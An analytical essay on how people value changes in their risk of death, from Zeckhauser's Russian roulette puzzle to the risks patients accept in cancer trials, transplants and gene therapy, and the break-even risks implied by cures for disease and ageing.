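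In *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* (1980), Milton Weinstein, Donald Shepard and Joseph Pliskin argued that the price of a given change in risk depends on whether a person is buying or selling safety, and on how much danger she is in to start with. The effect of the starting danger is the more surprising of the two, and a puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser illustrates it.

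In *Prospect Theory* (1979), a study of how people actually choose under risk, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player can pay to have one bullet removed first. They reported that most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three.

Expected utility gives the opposite answer if money is useless to the dead. Take the gamma 2 curve again. Removing the only bullet raises the woman's chance of survival from 5/6 to 1. She should pay until the utility of a safe but poorer life is 5/6 of 6, or 5, and that happens when she has given up half her consumption. With four bullets in the gun, removing one raises her chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6. She breaks even when

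3/6 × u(after paying) = 2/6 × 6

so u(after paying) is 4, and she should give up two thirds of her consumption. She pays more because half the time she will be dead and won't miss the money.

*Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on the economist Steven Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, compares removing both of two bullets with removing one of four, a version that most people find even harder to accept. Removing both bullets raises the woman's chance of survival from 4/6 to 1, so she should again pay until her utility is 4. The two prices are equal on any utility curve, because in each case survival becomes one and a half times as likely. Landsburg says that almost everyone fails this test.

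Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people don't weigh probabilities in proportion. Cutting the risk of death from one sixth to zero turns danger into safety, and it feels like a much larger change than cutting it from four sixths to three sixths, though both remove one chance in six. Regret may also play a part. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a forum post on the puzzle, describes the fear of dying because you were too stingy to pay a little more for complete safety. But someone who dies can't feel regret, so it is hard to see why she should pay extra to avoid it.

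The ordinary answer makes more sense for a person with a family. If the money is worth as much to her heirs as it is to her, the number of bullets in the gun doesn't affect what she should pay to remove one, and removing two is worth more than removing one. If her family would need the money even more once her salary stopped, she should pay most to remove the last bullet, as most people say they would. Many people who "fail" the test may have been thinking of their children.

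### Why the endangered care less about price

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, named the cause of this puzzle the "dead-anyway" effect. The more likely a person is to die, the more likely it is that any money she keeps will be useless to her. She therefore gives up less by spending it, and a patient with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure.

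In Pratt and Zeckhauser's main example, a person with 50 units of wealth faces a 25 percent risk of death and would pay 15.7 units, almost a third of his wealth, to cut it to 18.75 percent. But spending that much makes him poor, so each further unit is harder to give up. They call this the high-payment effect, and it can outweigh the tendency to pay more when the risk is higher. They also compare one expected death spread over 100 people with the same total risk concentrated on one person. The one person would pay more than the whole group combined for a safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk, but less for one that removes a quarter.

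Both effects raise the price for someone paid to take a risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that concentrating a risk on fewer people raises the total they must be paid. On the gamma 2 curve, 100 people who each accept a 0.05 percent risk need extra consumption totaling about 30 percent of one person's spending, which is the naive sum. One person who takes the whole 5 percent risk needs 46 percent.

A person already in danger would need even more money to accept an added risk. Suppose a woman has an even chance of dying this year and somebody offers to pay her to take on another 5 percentage points. Her chance of survival would fall from 50 to 45 percent, a loss of one tenth, so she would need three times her present consumption, as a healthy person would for a 10 percent risk. She has less to lose than the healthy person, but money is also worth less to her because she is less likely to live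 to spend it.

The effect depends on what she can do with her money in advance. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) traces Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation to a missing market for annuities and life insurance, and *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) takes up the same question. If a woman could trade the money she would leave at death for more money if she lives, she would no longer have money that is useless to her if she dies, and so would lose that reason to spend more on survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that the concentration of risk stops mattering when such markets are complete and fair. But nobody sells annuities to a person playing Russian roulette, and few insurers would offer fair terms to someone about to take a 5 percent risk of death.

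### Is death infinitely bad?

Some people refuse to weigh a prize against a risk of death at all. A reader of Econlib (2018), commenting on a proposed coin toss between death and endless life, wrote that "infinite death is much worse, than infinite life is good". If death is infinitely bad, no prize can make up for any chance of it.

Hardly anyone lives as though death were infinitely bad. Riding a motorbike for 28 miles carries a risk of about four micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), and cycling the same distance carries just over one, according to figures from the statistician David Spiegelhalter cited by the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2015). People run these risks to see a film or save a bus fare. *The fallacy of the one-sided bet*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that avoiding all exposure to radiation would mean never flying and never living in Denver.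 Even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so anyone who believes death is infinitely bad should refuse all of these risks.

Every option, even staying at home, carries some risk of death. A theory that treats death as an infinite loss therefore gives every option an infinitely bad expected outcome and can't rank them. More careful thought wouldn't solve this, so a defender of the theory can't just blame people's choices on carelessness. She could instead choose whichever option has the lowest probability of death, but she would then have to give up any pleasure, however great, that added the slightest danger, including a walk to see her mother. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories "infinity-obsessed" if they rank the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite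 one. Treating death as an infinite loss is similar, because it ranks avoiding the tiniest added chance of death above any finite benefit.

Another option is to ignore risks below some threshold, say 1 in 10,000, and treat everything above it as unacceptable. *Against the de minimis principle* argues that such a rule either leads people to ignore risks that nobody should ignore, including a person's certain death, or is one that ordinary people cannot apply. For example, a person who ignores a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 each time, and takes it fifty thousand times, is more than 99 percent likely to die.

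Howard and Matheson take a more sensible view in their collection. They allow that life may be infinitely valuable in a moral sense, but hold that a person can still rationally take on extra risks or pay to remove them. A person who says that no money could make her take a 15 percent risk of death may be right, even if she doesn't value her life infinitely. On the gamma 2 curve, a year of her life starts out worth six times her present yearly spending. Suppose she takes on risk in small steps and gets a fair price for each. By the time she has run a total risk of 10 percent and survived, she is spending three times as much as before, and another micromort costs ten times what the first one did. The price rises without limit as the total approaches 14.3 percent. She can therefore accept $10 for one micromort today and refuse any sum for 150,000 at once, a 15 percent risk, without contradicting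 herself.

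## What risk of death do patients accept for a cure?

A cure might justify a risk of death that no sum of money could, because curing a serious illness can improve a life much more than adding to an ordinary income can. If a sick man's life is worth 50 on a scale where the same life in good health is worth 100, his break-even risk of death for a treatment that cures him if he survives it is 1 − 50/100, or 50 percent.

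Patients in hospitals take gambles of this kind every day, and researchers have also surveyed patients about what risks they would take. Unlike survey answers, hospital choices carry real risk. But a very sick patient could also die without the treatment, so her choice is weaker evidence than it seems of how much she fears death.

### Volunteers for untested cancer drugs

A phase 1 trial is the first test of a treatment in people, and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. In cancer research, the volunteers are usually patients whose disease has kept growing despite the standard treatments. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,847 patients in 465 trials that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. The doctors running the trials attributed 93 deaths to the treatment, which is 0.7 percent of patients, or about 1 in 150.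 Another 1,018 patients died of other causes during the trials, mostly of their cancer.

Tumours shrank substantially in 12.2 percent of the patients whose response doctors assessed, and disappeared in 2.7 percent. The share whose tumours shrank substantially rose from 9.6 percent in 2000–05 to 18 percent in 2013–19, with no increase in deaths from treatment. It varied by disease, from 30.5 percent in ovarian cancer to 2.9 percent in pancreatic cancer, and was much lower in trials of a single drug than in trials of combinations. A third of the patients never had their response assessed. If none of them responded, the overall rate would be about 8 percent. Few of the trials tested a drug that nobody had taken before, so the odds may be different for volunteers in that kind of trial.

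Goel, Negassa and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Patients With Advanced Cancers*, followed 738 people who joined phase 1 trials at a cancer centre in the Bronx between 1999 and 2016. Half of them died within 8 to 12 months, depending on when they enrolled. Treatment killed 0.9 percent, and tumours shrank in 6.5 percent of those assessed. There was no untreated group, so the figures can't show whether the trials lengthened anyone's life.

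A 0.7 percent risk of death shortens the life of a phase 1 volunteer with nine months to live by about two days on average. The same risk would shorten the life of a healthy forty-year-old woman with forty years ahead of her by more than three months. The volunteer gives up about a fiftieth as much expected life as she would, so his choice is weak evidence that she should take the same risk for an equally uncertain prize.

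The volunteers may also overestimate the benefit. Goel and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly all patients said they had joined in the hope that their tumour would respond, though many also wanted to help others. Bioethicists call mistaking research for treatment the "therapeutic misconception". In *Proportion of Patients in Phase 1 Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments* (2019), 1.2 percent of 32,582 patients in a random sample of 1,000 trials received a drug at a dose that American regulators later approved for their cancer. Including treatments that expert guidelines recommend raises the figure to 3.6 percent.

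*Further evidence of clinical benefit* (Markman, 2008) disputes the view that the volunteers are deluded, objecting that critics relied on old trials with response rates below 6 percent. Later figures support that objection. But a tumour can shrink without the patient living any longer, and a drug that shrinks some tumours can still fail later tests. Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) reports that even in phase 2 trials, which test whether a treatment works, only about one patient in six receives a drug that regulators go on to approve. Jonathan Kimmelman, who led that study, told Healio that some patients would think those odds worth the burden and others wouldn't. That seems right, but a patient's choice can show what she thinks the odds are worth only if she knows them.

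Parents make this choice for their children, whose risk may be higher than that of adults. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 trials and found that tumours shrank in 3.2 percent of children with solid cancers, while 27.9 percent of children with blood cancers responded. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that 2.1 percent of children in the same study had fatal side effects, three times the adult figure from the National Cancer Institute, though the two studies counted in different ways. Results look better in the more recent *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, where a quarter of 242 courses of trial treatment produced a response.

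### Transplants and engineered cells

Some established treatments are much more dangerous than a phase 1 trial. In a donor stem-cell transplant, doctors destroy the patient's bone marrow with chemotherapy or radiation, then replace it with a donor's blood-forming cells. The donor's immune cells can kill leftover cancer, but they can also attack the patient's organs, and infections are a serious danger until the new immune system works. In CAR-T therapy, technicians take the patient's immune cells, add a gene that makes them attack the cancer, and return them to the patient.

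Doctors measure the danger of these treatments by non-relapse mortality, which counts deaths from any cause except the cancer. Two studies report it for CAR-T in lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. *Organ complications after CD19 CAR T-cell therapy for large B cell lymphoma* covers 492 patients in a European registry, and *Baseline Spleen Volume is Independently Associated With Survival* covers 88 whose lymphoma had returned or resisted earlier treatment. *Integrating CAR T-Cell Therapy and Transplantation* compares donor transplants for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in patients who had reached remission through chemotherapy and in those who had reached it through CAR-T. *Comparable outcomes in patients with B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia* makes the same comparison for transplants from half-matched donors.

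| Treatment | Deaths from causes other than the cancer | Patients still alive |
|---|---|---|
| CAR-T for lymphoma, 492 patients | 5.2% within 1 year | 53.5% at 1 year |
| CAR-T for lymphoma, 88 patients | 10.5% within 2 years | 56.4% at 2 years |
| Donor transplant for leukaemia, after chemotherapy | 16.7% within 1 year, 23.1% within 4 | 65.4% at 4 years |
| Donor transplant for leukaemia, after CAR-T | 11.1% within 1 year, 18.7% within 4 | 70.2% at 4 years |
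| Half-matched transplant for leukaemia, after chemotherapy | 13.7% within 2 years | 71.5% at 2 years |
| Half-matched transplant for leukaemia, after CAR-T | 3.9% within 2 years | 87.9% at 2 years |

The differences between the chemotherapy and CAR-T groups could be chance, since the studies were small.

*Outcomes in refractory diffuse large B-cell lymphoma* (Crump et al., 2017) found that, before CAR-T, about 20 percent of patients whose lymphoma had stopped responding to chemotherapy were alive two years later. With CAR-T the figure is about 56 percent. If a patient cares only about being alive in two years, her break-even risk is 1 − 20/56, or about 64 percent. CAR-T could carry an extra 64 percent chance of killing her on the first day, and her chance of being alive in two years would be no lower than without it. The real difference in survival is probably smaller, because patients have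 to be fairly fit, and live long enough for the cells to be made, before they can have CAR-T. Even so, someone who accepts CAR-T is mostly reducing her risk of death, so her choice doesn't show that she would take a 5 percent risk for a prize if she were well.

The danger can also last for years. In *Five-year follow-up of patients with relapsed/refractory mantle cell lymphoma*, a study of a different lymphoma, deaths from causes other than the lymphoma among patients who had responded to CAR-T rose from 1.7 percent after one year to 19 percent after five. Some of these patients would have died of unrelated causes anyway, but the first-year figure understates their risk.

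The leukaemia patients are closer to the woman in the gamble. They had their transplants in remission, when doctors could find little or no sign of the disease, and many of them probably felt well. In the chemotherapy group, 5.1 percent died of something other than leukaemia within 100 days. They accepted this risk because the leukaemia was likely to come back, and few people survive a relapse. *Outcome of 609 adults after relapse of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Fielding et al., 2007) reports that 7 percent were alive five years after relapse. A patient who feels well can therefore rationally accept a several-percent risk of death, but she does it to escape a likely death soon afterwards.

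People with sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder that deforms red blood cells, have more time to decide. The disease causes severe pain and organ damage and shortens life by decades, but most children with it in rich countries grow up. A transplant can cure them. In an international survey of 1,000 patients who received transplants from a matched brother or sister, Gluckman and colleagues (2017) found that 93 percent were alive five years later. These families accepted a risk of roughly 7 percent when the alternative was a hard, shorter life rather than death within a year or two. But many families never seek a transplant, and many who do have no matched donor, so the survey covers mainly people who were willing to take the risk.

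### When a gene therapy killed two patients

Regulators sometimes have to decide whether patients may keep taking a risk. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly of boys, in which the muscles waste away. Boys with it usually stop walking around age twelve and die in their twenties or thirties. Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta, is a single infusion of a virus that carries a shortened version of the gene they lack.

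In 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving the drug. About 900 patients had received it by then, so the overall death rate was about 0.2 percent. Only a minority of those patients had already lost the ability to walk, and their death rate was probably around 1 percent.

The benefit is less certain than the danger. In the main trial, EMBARK, 125 boys aged four to seven received either Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, the treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and the placebo group 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some other measures, such as the time a boy took to get up from the floor, favoured the drug.

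In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused at first but agreed a few days later. Within about a week, it resumed supplying boys who could walk, with the FDA's permission. In November, the agency restricted the drug to patients aged four and over who can still walk and added its strongest warning.

The new limit excludes the boys whose disease is most advanced, and their families might be the most willing to take the risk. The limit is still defensible because there is little evidence that the drug helps older boys, and they are heavier and so receive more of the virus, which may explain why their livers failed. A family's willingness to take a 1 percent risk is a reason to allow it only if the treatment offers some benefit.

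Parents disagree about whether a 1 percent risk of death is acceptable. *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports what 17 parents thought of a hypothetical gene therapy with that risk. Seven found it highly worrying or unacceptable, and one couldn't decide. These parents already had a child with a rare disease, and some felt that rare misfortunes came to them more often than to others. "When you're the one percent, it's not a good feeling", said one parent, who still expected to take the risk because the disease is so brutal. Several would have preferred to wait until their son was old enough to help decide.

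Willingness to accept a treatment depends on the setting as well as the risk. In *Preferences for gene therapy in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, nearly all the patients and caregivers interviewed were willing to use gene therapy, but six patients and five caregivers said they would not use it in a clinical trial.

### Asking patients directly: the standard gamble

The standard gamble is a survey question that health economists use to measure how bad an illness is. A patient chooses between living with the illness for certain and taking a treatment that kills with probability p and otherwise restores full health. The interviewer varies p until the patient finds the two equally good. If death is 0 and full health is 1, the utility of living with the illness is 1 − p. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk therefore values life with the illness at 0.9. This method uses the break-even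 formula in reverse, to work out the utility from the risk the patient would accept.

Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019), in *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, surveyed 200 people with HIV at two Boston hospitals. The patients' average age was 52, and modern drugs had kept nearly all of them stable, with close to normal life expectancy. The researchers described a treatment that would kill some people and cure the rest, and asked each person for the highest risk of death they would accept. The 179 who answered gave a median of 10 percent, but 18 percent would accept no risk and 26 percent would accept a risk above 50 percent.

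The median is surprisingly close to the risk that the patients' expectations imply. On a scale from 0 (dead) to 100 (the best health at their age), they expected on average to be at 77.7 in five years with their current treatment and at 89.1 if cured. The break-even risk of death is therefore 1 − 77.7/89.1, or 12.8 percent.

At the individual level, people who expected a cure to improve their health a lot didn't accept noticeably more risk than people who expected little improvement. After Murray and colleagues adjusted for other factors, people accepted more risk if they had a job, had more money to spare, or expected serious side effects from their drugs. Employed people accepted an extra 15 percentage points of risk. One guess is that people with comfortable lives may have more to enjoy in good health, so they accept more risk for a cure even though they should be harder to tempt with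 money.

There are good reasons to doubt the numbers. Of the 179 people, 24 contradicted themselves, for example by refusing a 1 percent risk and then naming a higher maximum. Others were too pessimistic about their treatment. The median respondent put the chance that the virus would stop responding to treatment within 20 years at 30 percent, but in a study that Murray and colleagues cite, fewer than 10 percent had such a failure within ten years, and most of those who did were alive five years later. Patients who overestimate the chance of treatment failure will accept too high a risk of death to avoid it.

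The oddest result is that 26 percent said they would probably or definitely take a treatment with a 99 percent chance of killing them. Some of the same researchers interviewed 22 other people with HIV to find out why, and aidsmap's *I’m prepared to die to be cured of HIV* describes what they heard. Six of the 22 would accept a 99 or 100 percent risk. One of them seemed to expect to survive and talk about it on the news. Most were thinking of research that would save others. One said, "I would volunteer to be the one to die if 99 could be cured", which is admirable but doesn't show what risk that person would accept for their own cure.

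The high answers shouldn't count as break-even risks, because those people were giving their lives for others rather than gambling for a prize. The researchers also noted that people are much less willing to take risks when asked a more specific question, such as whether they would stop their HIV drugs for a study. Even the 10 percent median is probably too high. On the gamma 2 curve, a 10 percent risk of death is worth three times a person's present spending for the rest of her life. It would be surprising if half of these patients valued a cure for a well-controlled infection that much.

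### Maximum acceptable risk

A discrete-choice survey avoids asking anyone to name a probability. Each respondent sees a series of pairs of imaginary treatments and picks one from each pair. Treatment A might control symptoms well and carry a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a fatal infection, while B controls them poorly and carries none. From thousands of such choices, economists estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a treatment's appeal. They then calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the largest added chance of death that respondents would accept for a stated benefit:

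maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit ÷ loss of value per percentage point of risk

If relief from severe symptoms adds 1.2 to a treatment's appeal and each percentage point of yearly risk subtracts 1.5, the maximum acceptable risk is 0.8 percent a year. This simple calculation assumes that the second percentage point matters as much as the first, which may not be true.

The economist Reed Johnson and his colleagues used the method in two well-known studies. In *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (2007), they surveyed 580 people with a painful inflammation of the gut. For a large improvement in symptoms, patients would on average accept a yearly risk of a fatal side effect somewhat below 1 percent. In *Multiple Sclerosis Patients' Benefit-Risk Preferences* (2009), 651 people with a gradually disabling disease of the nervous system chose between treatments. For fewer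 relapses and two more years before their disability worsened, they would on average accept a yearly risk of about 0.4 percent of dying from liver failure, or of dying or becoming severely disabled from a brain infection called PML.

These patients have also faced a real choice of this kind. The makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it in 2005 after several patients developed PML. Patients then testified to the FDA that they wanted it back, and in 2006 the agency let it return with restrictions. The estimated risk of PML was then about 1 in 1,000 over a year and a half of treatment, well below the risk the survey suggests patients would accept. In this case, what patients asked the FDA for was consistent with their survey answers.

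A risk of 0.4 percent a year adds up to 3.9 percent over ten years, though the patient, like the logger, can stop before then.

The HIV patients' median of 10 percent is far higher, although most of them were less ill. This is partly because they were offered a permanent cure rather than a year of fewer symptoms, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. Murray and colleagues let people choose any number up to 100 after practice examples of 1 and 99 percent, and people who are unsure of their answer may drift towards the middle. Discrete-choice surveys show only small risks, so they can't easily produce large answers. The true figure for a one-off cure could be well below 10 percent, and neither method can show how far below.

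### Do sicker patients accept more?

If the break-even formula describes patients well, those with more to gain from a cure should accept more risk. Comparisons between diseases mostly fit this prediction. *Different diseases, different needs* used a threshold survey, in which researchers change a risk step by step until the respondent switches treatments. Of the respondents with type 1 Gaucher disease, which has a good treatment, 80 percent kept their current treatment whatever the risk of mild side effects from a gene therapy. Of the men with Fabry disease, which damages the heart and kidneys even under treatment, 71 percent always chose gene therapy. The difference is large, though only 17 men with Fabry disease took part and the question wasn't about death.

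People say they would risk even more if they were near death. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71 percent of respondents with HIV said that if they had less than six months to live, they would join a study of a probably dangerous treatment to help find a cure. So did 41 percent of respondents without HIV, who would not benefit from a cure themselves.

Within a single disease, the pattern is much weaker. *Bone Marrow Transplantation for Sickle Cell Disease* (Kodish and colleagues, 1991) reports a standard gamble put to 67 parents of children with the disease. Just over half would accept some risk of death for a certain cure, 37 percent would accept a risk of at least 15 percent, and 12 percent would accept a risk of 50 percent or more. The severity of the child's illness made no detectable difference. In the HIV survey, people in worse health tended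 to accept more risk, but the link was no longer clear once Murray and colleagues allowed for other factors. Fear, hope, family circumstances and trust in doctors may vary enough between people to hide the effect of severity.

The parents who refused any risk may still have been consistent. They may have thought that life with sickle cell disease was nearly as good as life without it, or hoped for a safer cure later. A parent may also feel that her child's death from a treatment she chose would be worse than the same death from the disease. The formula leaves out that feeling, though many people would share it.

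### What healthy volunteers are allowed to risk

Healthy people who volunteer for medical research face far smaller risks. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after the trial of Nazi doctors, forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable people, except perhaps when the researchers are also subjects. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's research code, requires risks to be proportionate to expected benefits, as *Risk and benefit for targeted therapy agents in paediatric phase I trials* notes. A drug trial offers a healthy volunteer no medical benefit, so only the value of the knowledge can justify her risk.

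American regulations use a similar balance and set no numerical limit for adults, but they are more explicit about children. A healthy child may normally take part in research only if the risks are no greater than those of everyday life. A sick child may face slightly more risk in research on her own condition, and still more if the treatment might help her.

Ethics boards are cautious in practice. *Quantifying the risks of non-oncology phase I research in healthy volunteers* (Emanuel and colleagues, 2015) found no deaths among about 11,000 participants in 394 trials. At the cancer patients' death rate of 0.7 percent, about 74 would have died.

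People who are only mildly ill fall in between. Jesse Gelsinger was eighteen and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In 1999 he joined a gene-therapy safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was not expected to help him, and he died four days after the infusion. The FDA responded by halting the university's gene-therapy trials, whereas nobody would have closed a leukaemia ward because one transplant patient had died.

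The same caution applies to research on an HIV cure, because people on modern drugs have so much to lose. *'Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?'* reports interviews with patients, scientists, policy-makers and bioethicists. One policy-maker thought a study would probably be too dangerous if more than 2 or 3 percent of patients were likely to suffer a very serious reaction. Some patients set no upper limit. The median respondent in Boston would have accepted a 10 percent risk of death, three to five times the policy-maker's limit for serious harm of any kind.

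Healthy people may take somewhat larger risks when someone they love will benefit. Massie and colleagues (2024) studied thirty years of American kidney donations and found that about 1 donor in 10,000 now dies within three months of the operation. That is roughly 100 micromorts, the same risk as working for a year in the warehouse with the old forklifts.

In *Limits on risks for healthy volunteers in biomedical research* (2012), the philosopher David Resnik argues that researchers shouldn't expose healthy people to more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, including death. He admits that this is paternalistic, but thinks it is justified because volunteers usually don't fully understand the risks. A Space Shuttle flight, with a 1.5 percent risk of death, would have exceeded his limit. But his reason for the limit is weaker for astronauts, who understand the danger better than most patients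 understand theirs.

Resnik's limit is meant for studies that offer volunteers no medical benefit. If a drug might give a healthy woman decades of extra life, an ethics board would have to weigh her risk against her own potential gain, as it does for patients. To do that, it would need an estimate of how many years the drug could add.

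## How many years of life would cures for disease and ageing add?

If nobody died of cancer, life expectancy at birth in Japan would rise by about three years. Ending heart disease would add just over one year. These gains are small, which limits the risk that a healthy person could sensibly take for either cure.

### Removing one cause of death

A life table follows an imaginary group of newborns who face this year's death rates at every age. Statisticians work out what share of the group is still alive at each birthday, and adding up those shares gives life expectancy. To estimate how many years a cure for cancer would add, they set the cancer death rate to zero at every age, leave the rates for other causes unchanged, and recalculate life expectancy. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death* (2020) notes that the result is a thought experiment, not a forecast.

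Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare publishes such a calculation every year. In 2025, life expectancy was 81.35 years for Japanese men and 87.33 for women, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025* (2026). The table shows how many years removing each cause of death would add.

| Cause removed | Men, from birth | Women, from birth | Men, from age 75 | Women, from age 75 |
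|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.07 | 2.66 | 1.81 | 1.30 |
| Heart disease | 1.36 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| All three | 5.84 | 4.77 | 3.60 | 3.02 |

Figures from other countries are similar. In South Korea's table for 2024, ending cancer adds 3.3 years and ending heart disease adds 1.2, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Asia Business Daily reports that ending cancer adds 4.1 years for Korean men and 2.5 for women. The older *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* give almost 4 years for heart disease and more than 3 for cancer.

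These gains are low partly because they are averages. A boy born in Japan in 2025 has a 25 percent chance of eventually dying of cancer. If a cure adds 3.07 years on average across all boys, it adds about 12 years for each boy it saves and nothing for the rest. A man who already has a deadly cancer therefore stands to gain far more than a healthy man.

The other reason is that people saved by the cure soon die of something else. An adult's mortality hazard, the probability of dying within the next year, doubles roughly every eight years. If a cure removes a quarter of all deaths at every age, a man's hazard falls to what it was about 3.3 years earlier, because a hazard with this doubling time takes that long to grow by a third. After another 3.3 years it is back where it started, so the cure adds about 3.3 years of life. By the same arithmetic, a cure for half of all deaths at every age adds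 only about eight years, and a cure for nine tenths adds about 27.

*The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* (2012) estimates that ending all cardiovascular disease would add 2.87 years of life. It argues that the gain is small because patients who survive heart disease are likely to die of diabetes, cancer or Alzheimer's within a couple of years. That seems too pessimistic. In the Japanese table, ending heart disease adds 1.36 years to men's life expectancy. If that whole gain goes to the 13.6 percent of men who would have died of it, they live about ten more years on average.

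But the table's assumption that those men would be as healthy as everyone else their age is too optimistic. *The rise in the number of long-term survivors from different diseases* (2020) examined two decades of Swedish data. Better treatment of heart attacks and strokes raised life expectancy, but the net contribution of breast and colon cancer was slightly negative, even though patients with both were living longer after diagnosis. The number of long-term survivors was growing, and in old age they died at higher rates than the population as a whole.

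### Ending every disease of old age

Curing one disease leaves people exposed to the others, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if all the cures arrived together. In *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to sort 304 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which they do most harm. Three groups do most of their harm in infancy, early adulthood and late adulthood respectively. The burden of the fourth, which includes heart disease, type 2 diabetes, dementia and several cancers, keeps rising with age.

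Eliminating the fourth group, the diseases of ageing, would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, raising it from 73 to just over 90. Eliminating the infant group would add 3.3 years, the late-adult group 1.2 and the early-adult group 0.8. Only the diseases of ageing bring increasing returns. By 2050, halving them would improve world health about 2.2 times as much as cutting them by a quarter, and ending them about 5.9 times as much. This is because people who no longer die of heart disease at 75 are still alive at 85 to benefit from a cure for dementia.

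Even then, nobody would live for centuries, because old people would remain vulnerable to infections and other diseases outside the group. Ashwin and colleagues call complete elimination extreme and unrealistic. They also warn that they grouped the diseases statistically, which doesn't show that the diseases share one biological cause or that anyone could change the biology behind them.

### Slower ageing and no ageing

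A drug that slowed ageing would work on all these diseases at once. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, model it by multiplying a person's age by a constant. If the constant is 0.9, an 80-year-old has the health and yearly risk of death of a 72-year-old. That risk is about half the usual one at 80. By 89, she has the health and risk of death that she would have had at 80 without the drug. *Tragedy and delight* (2011) makes the same point about laboratory animals in which researchers have slowed ageing. They die later, but mostly of the diseases of old age, and their lifetime chance of getting those diseases probably changes little.

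If the constant is zero, ageing stops, and her hazard never rises. Someone with the same probability h of dying every year lives another 1/h years on average, just as a die that shows a six one time in six takes six throws on average to produce one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this to healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, whose hazard is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. Most deaths at that age come from external causes such as accidents. At 0.07 percent, life expectancy is

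1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

The ends of his range give averages of 2,000 and 1,250 years, but individual lives would vary widely in length. At an annual death risk of 0.07 percent, about 7 percent of people would die within the first century, half within 990 years, and one in twenty would live past 4,200.

Small dangers would also shorten such long lives a great deal. An unageing logger, with an extra risk of death of about 107 in 100,000 a year at today's rates, could expect to live only about 560 years. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since the technology that stopped ageing might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. He may be right, but the death rate of twenty-year-olds in peaceful rich countries is a poor guide to the wars and pandemics of the next thousand years. If these added a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, life expectancy would be just under 600 years.

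A death rate that stays flat with age is biologically conceivable. In 2018, biologists reported that the death rate of captive naked mole-rats didn't rise with age, based on records of several thousand animals, though other researchers have questioned this. Nobody has produced this effect in a species that normally ages as humans do.

### Turning years into a break-even risk

Suppose a person counts every year of life equally and cares about nothing else. Write L0 for the years she has left without the prize and L1 for the years she would have with it. She breaks even when (1 − p) × L1 = L0, so

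break-even risk = 1 − L0 ÷ L1

This is the formula from the first section, with years in place of utility. Bostrom uses 40 for L0, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of the median person alive. It is also close to the 39.5 years that a forty-year-old American has left in Scott and colleagues' model.

| Prize, for someone with 40 years left | Extra years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
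| One more year | 1 | 2.4% |
| Enough for a 5 percent risk | 2.1 | 5% |
| Never dying of cancer | about 3 | 7% |
| Enough for one bullet in six | 8 | 16.7% |
| No diseases of ageing | about 17 | 30% |
| A longer life that still ends in old age | 20 | 33% |
| Halted ageing | 1,360 | 97% |

The small prizes in this table are more surprising than the large one. By this measure, for a healthy forty-year-old, a cure for cancer would justify a 5 percent risk of death, and eight extra years of life would justify a round of Russian roulette.

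An 80-year-old American can expect to live about 8.4 more years, so three extra years would justify a 26 percent risk for her instead of 7 percent. About five extra months would be enough to justify a 5 percent risk. A cure for one disease would also give her less, since eliminating cancer in Japan would add less than two years of life expectancy at 75. But even one extra year would justify a risk of more than 10 percent.

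The value of 40 years for L0 may be too low, since global life expectancy rose by about three years a decade between 1973 and 2023. If ordinary medical progress would let the forty-year-old live 45 more years without the drug, a drug that gave her 60 would justify a 25 percent risk instead of 33 percent.

Many people would also not value a year at 95 as much as next year, but the formula weights them equally. Economists who put a money value on longer life usually don't weight years equally either. In Scott and colleagues' model, a forty-year-old American would pay about $334,000 to slow her ageing enough to add one year to her life expectancy, but only $190,000 for the thirtieth such year, because the later gains are further away.

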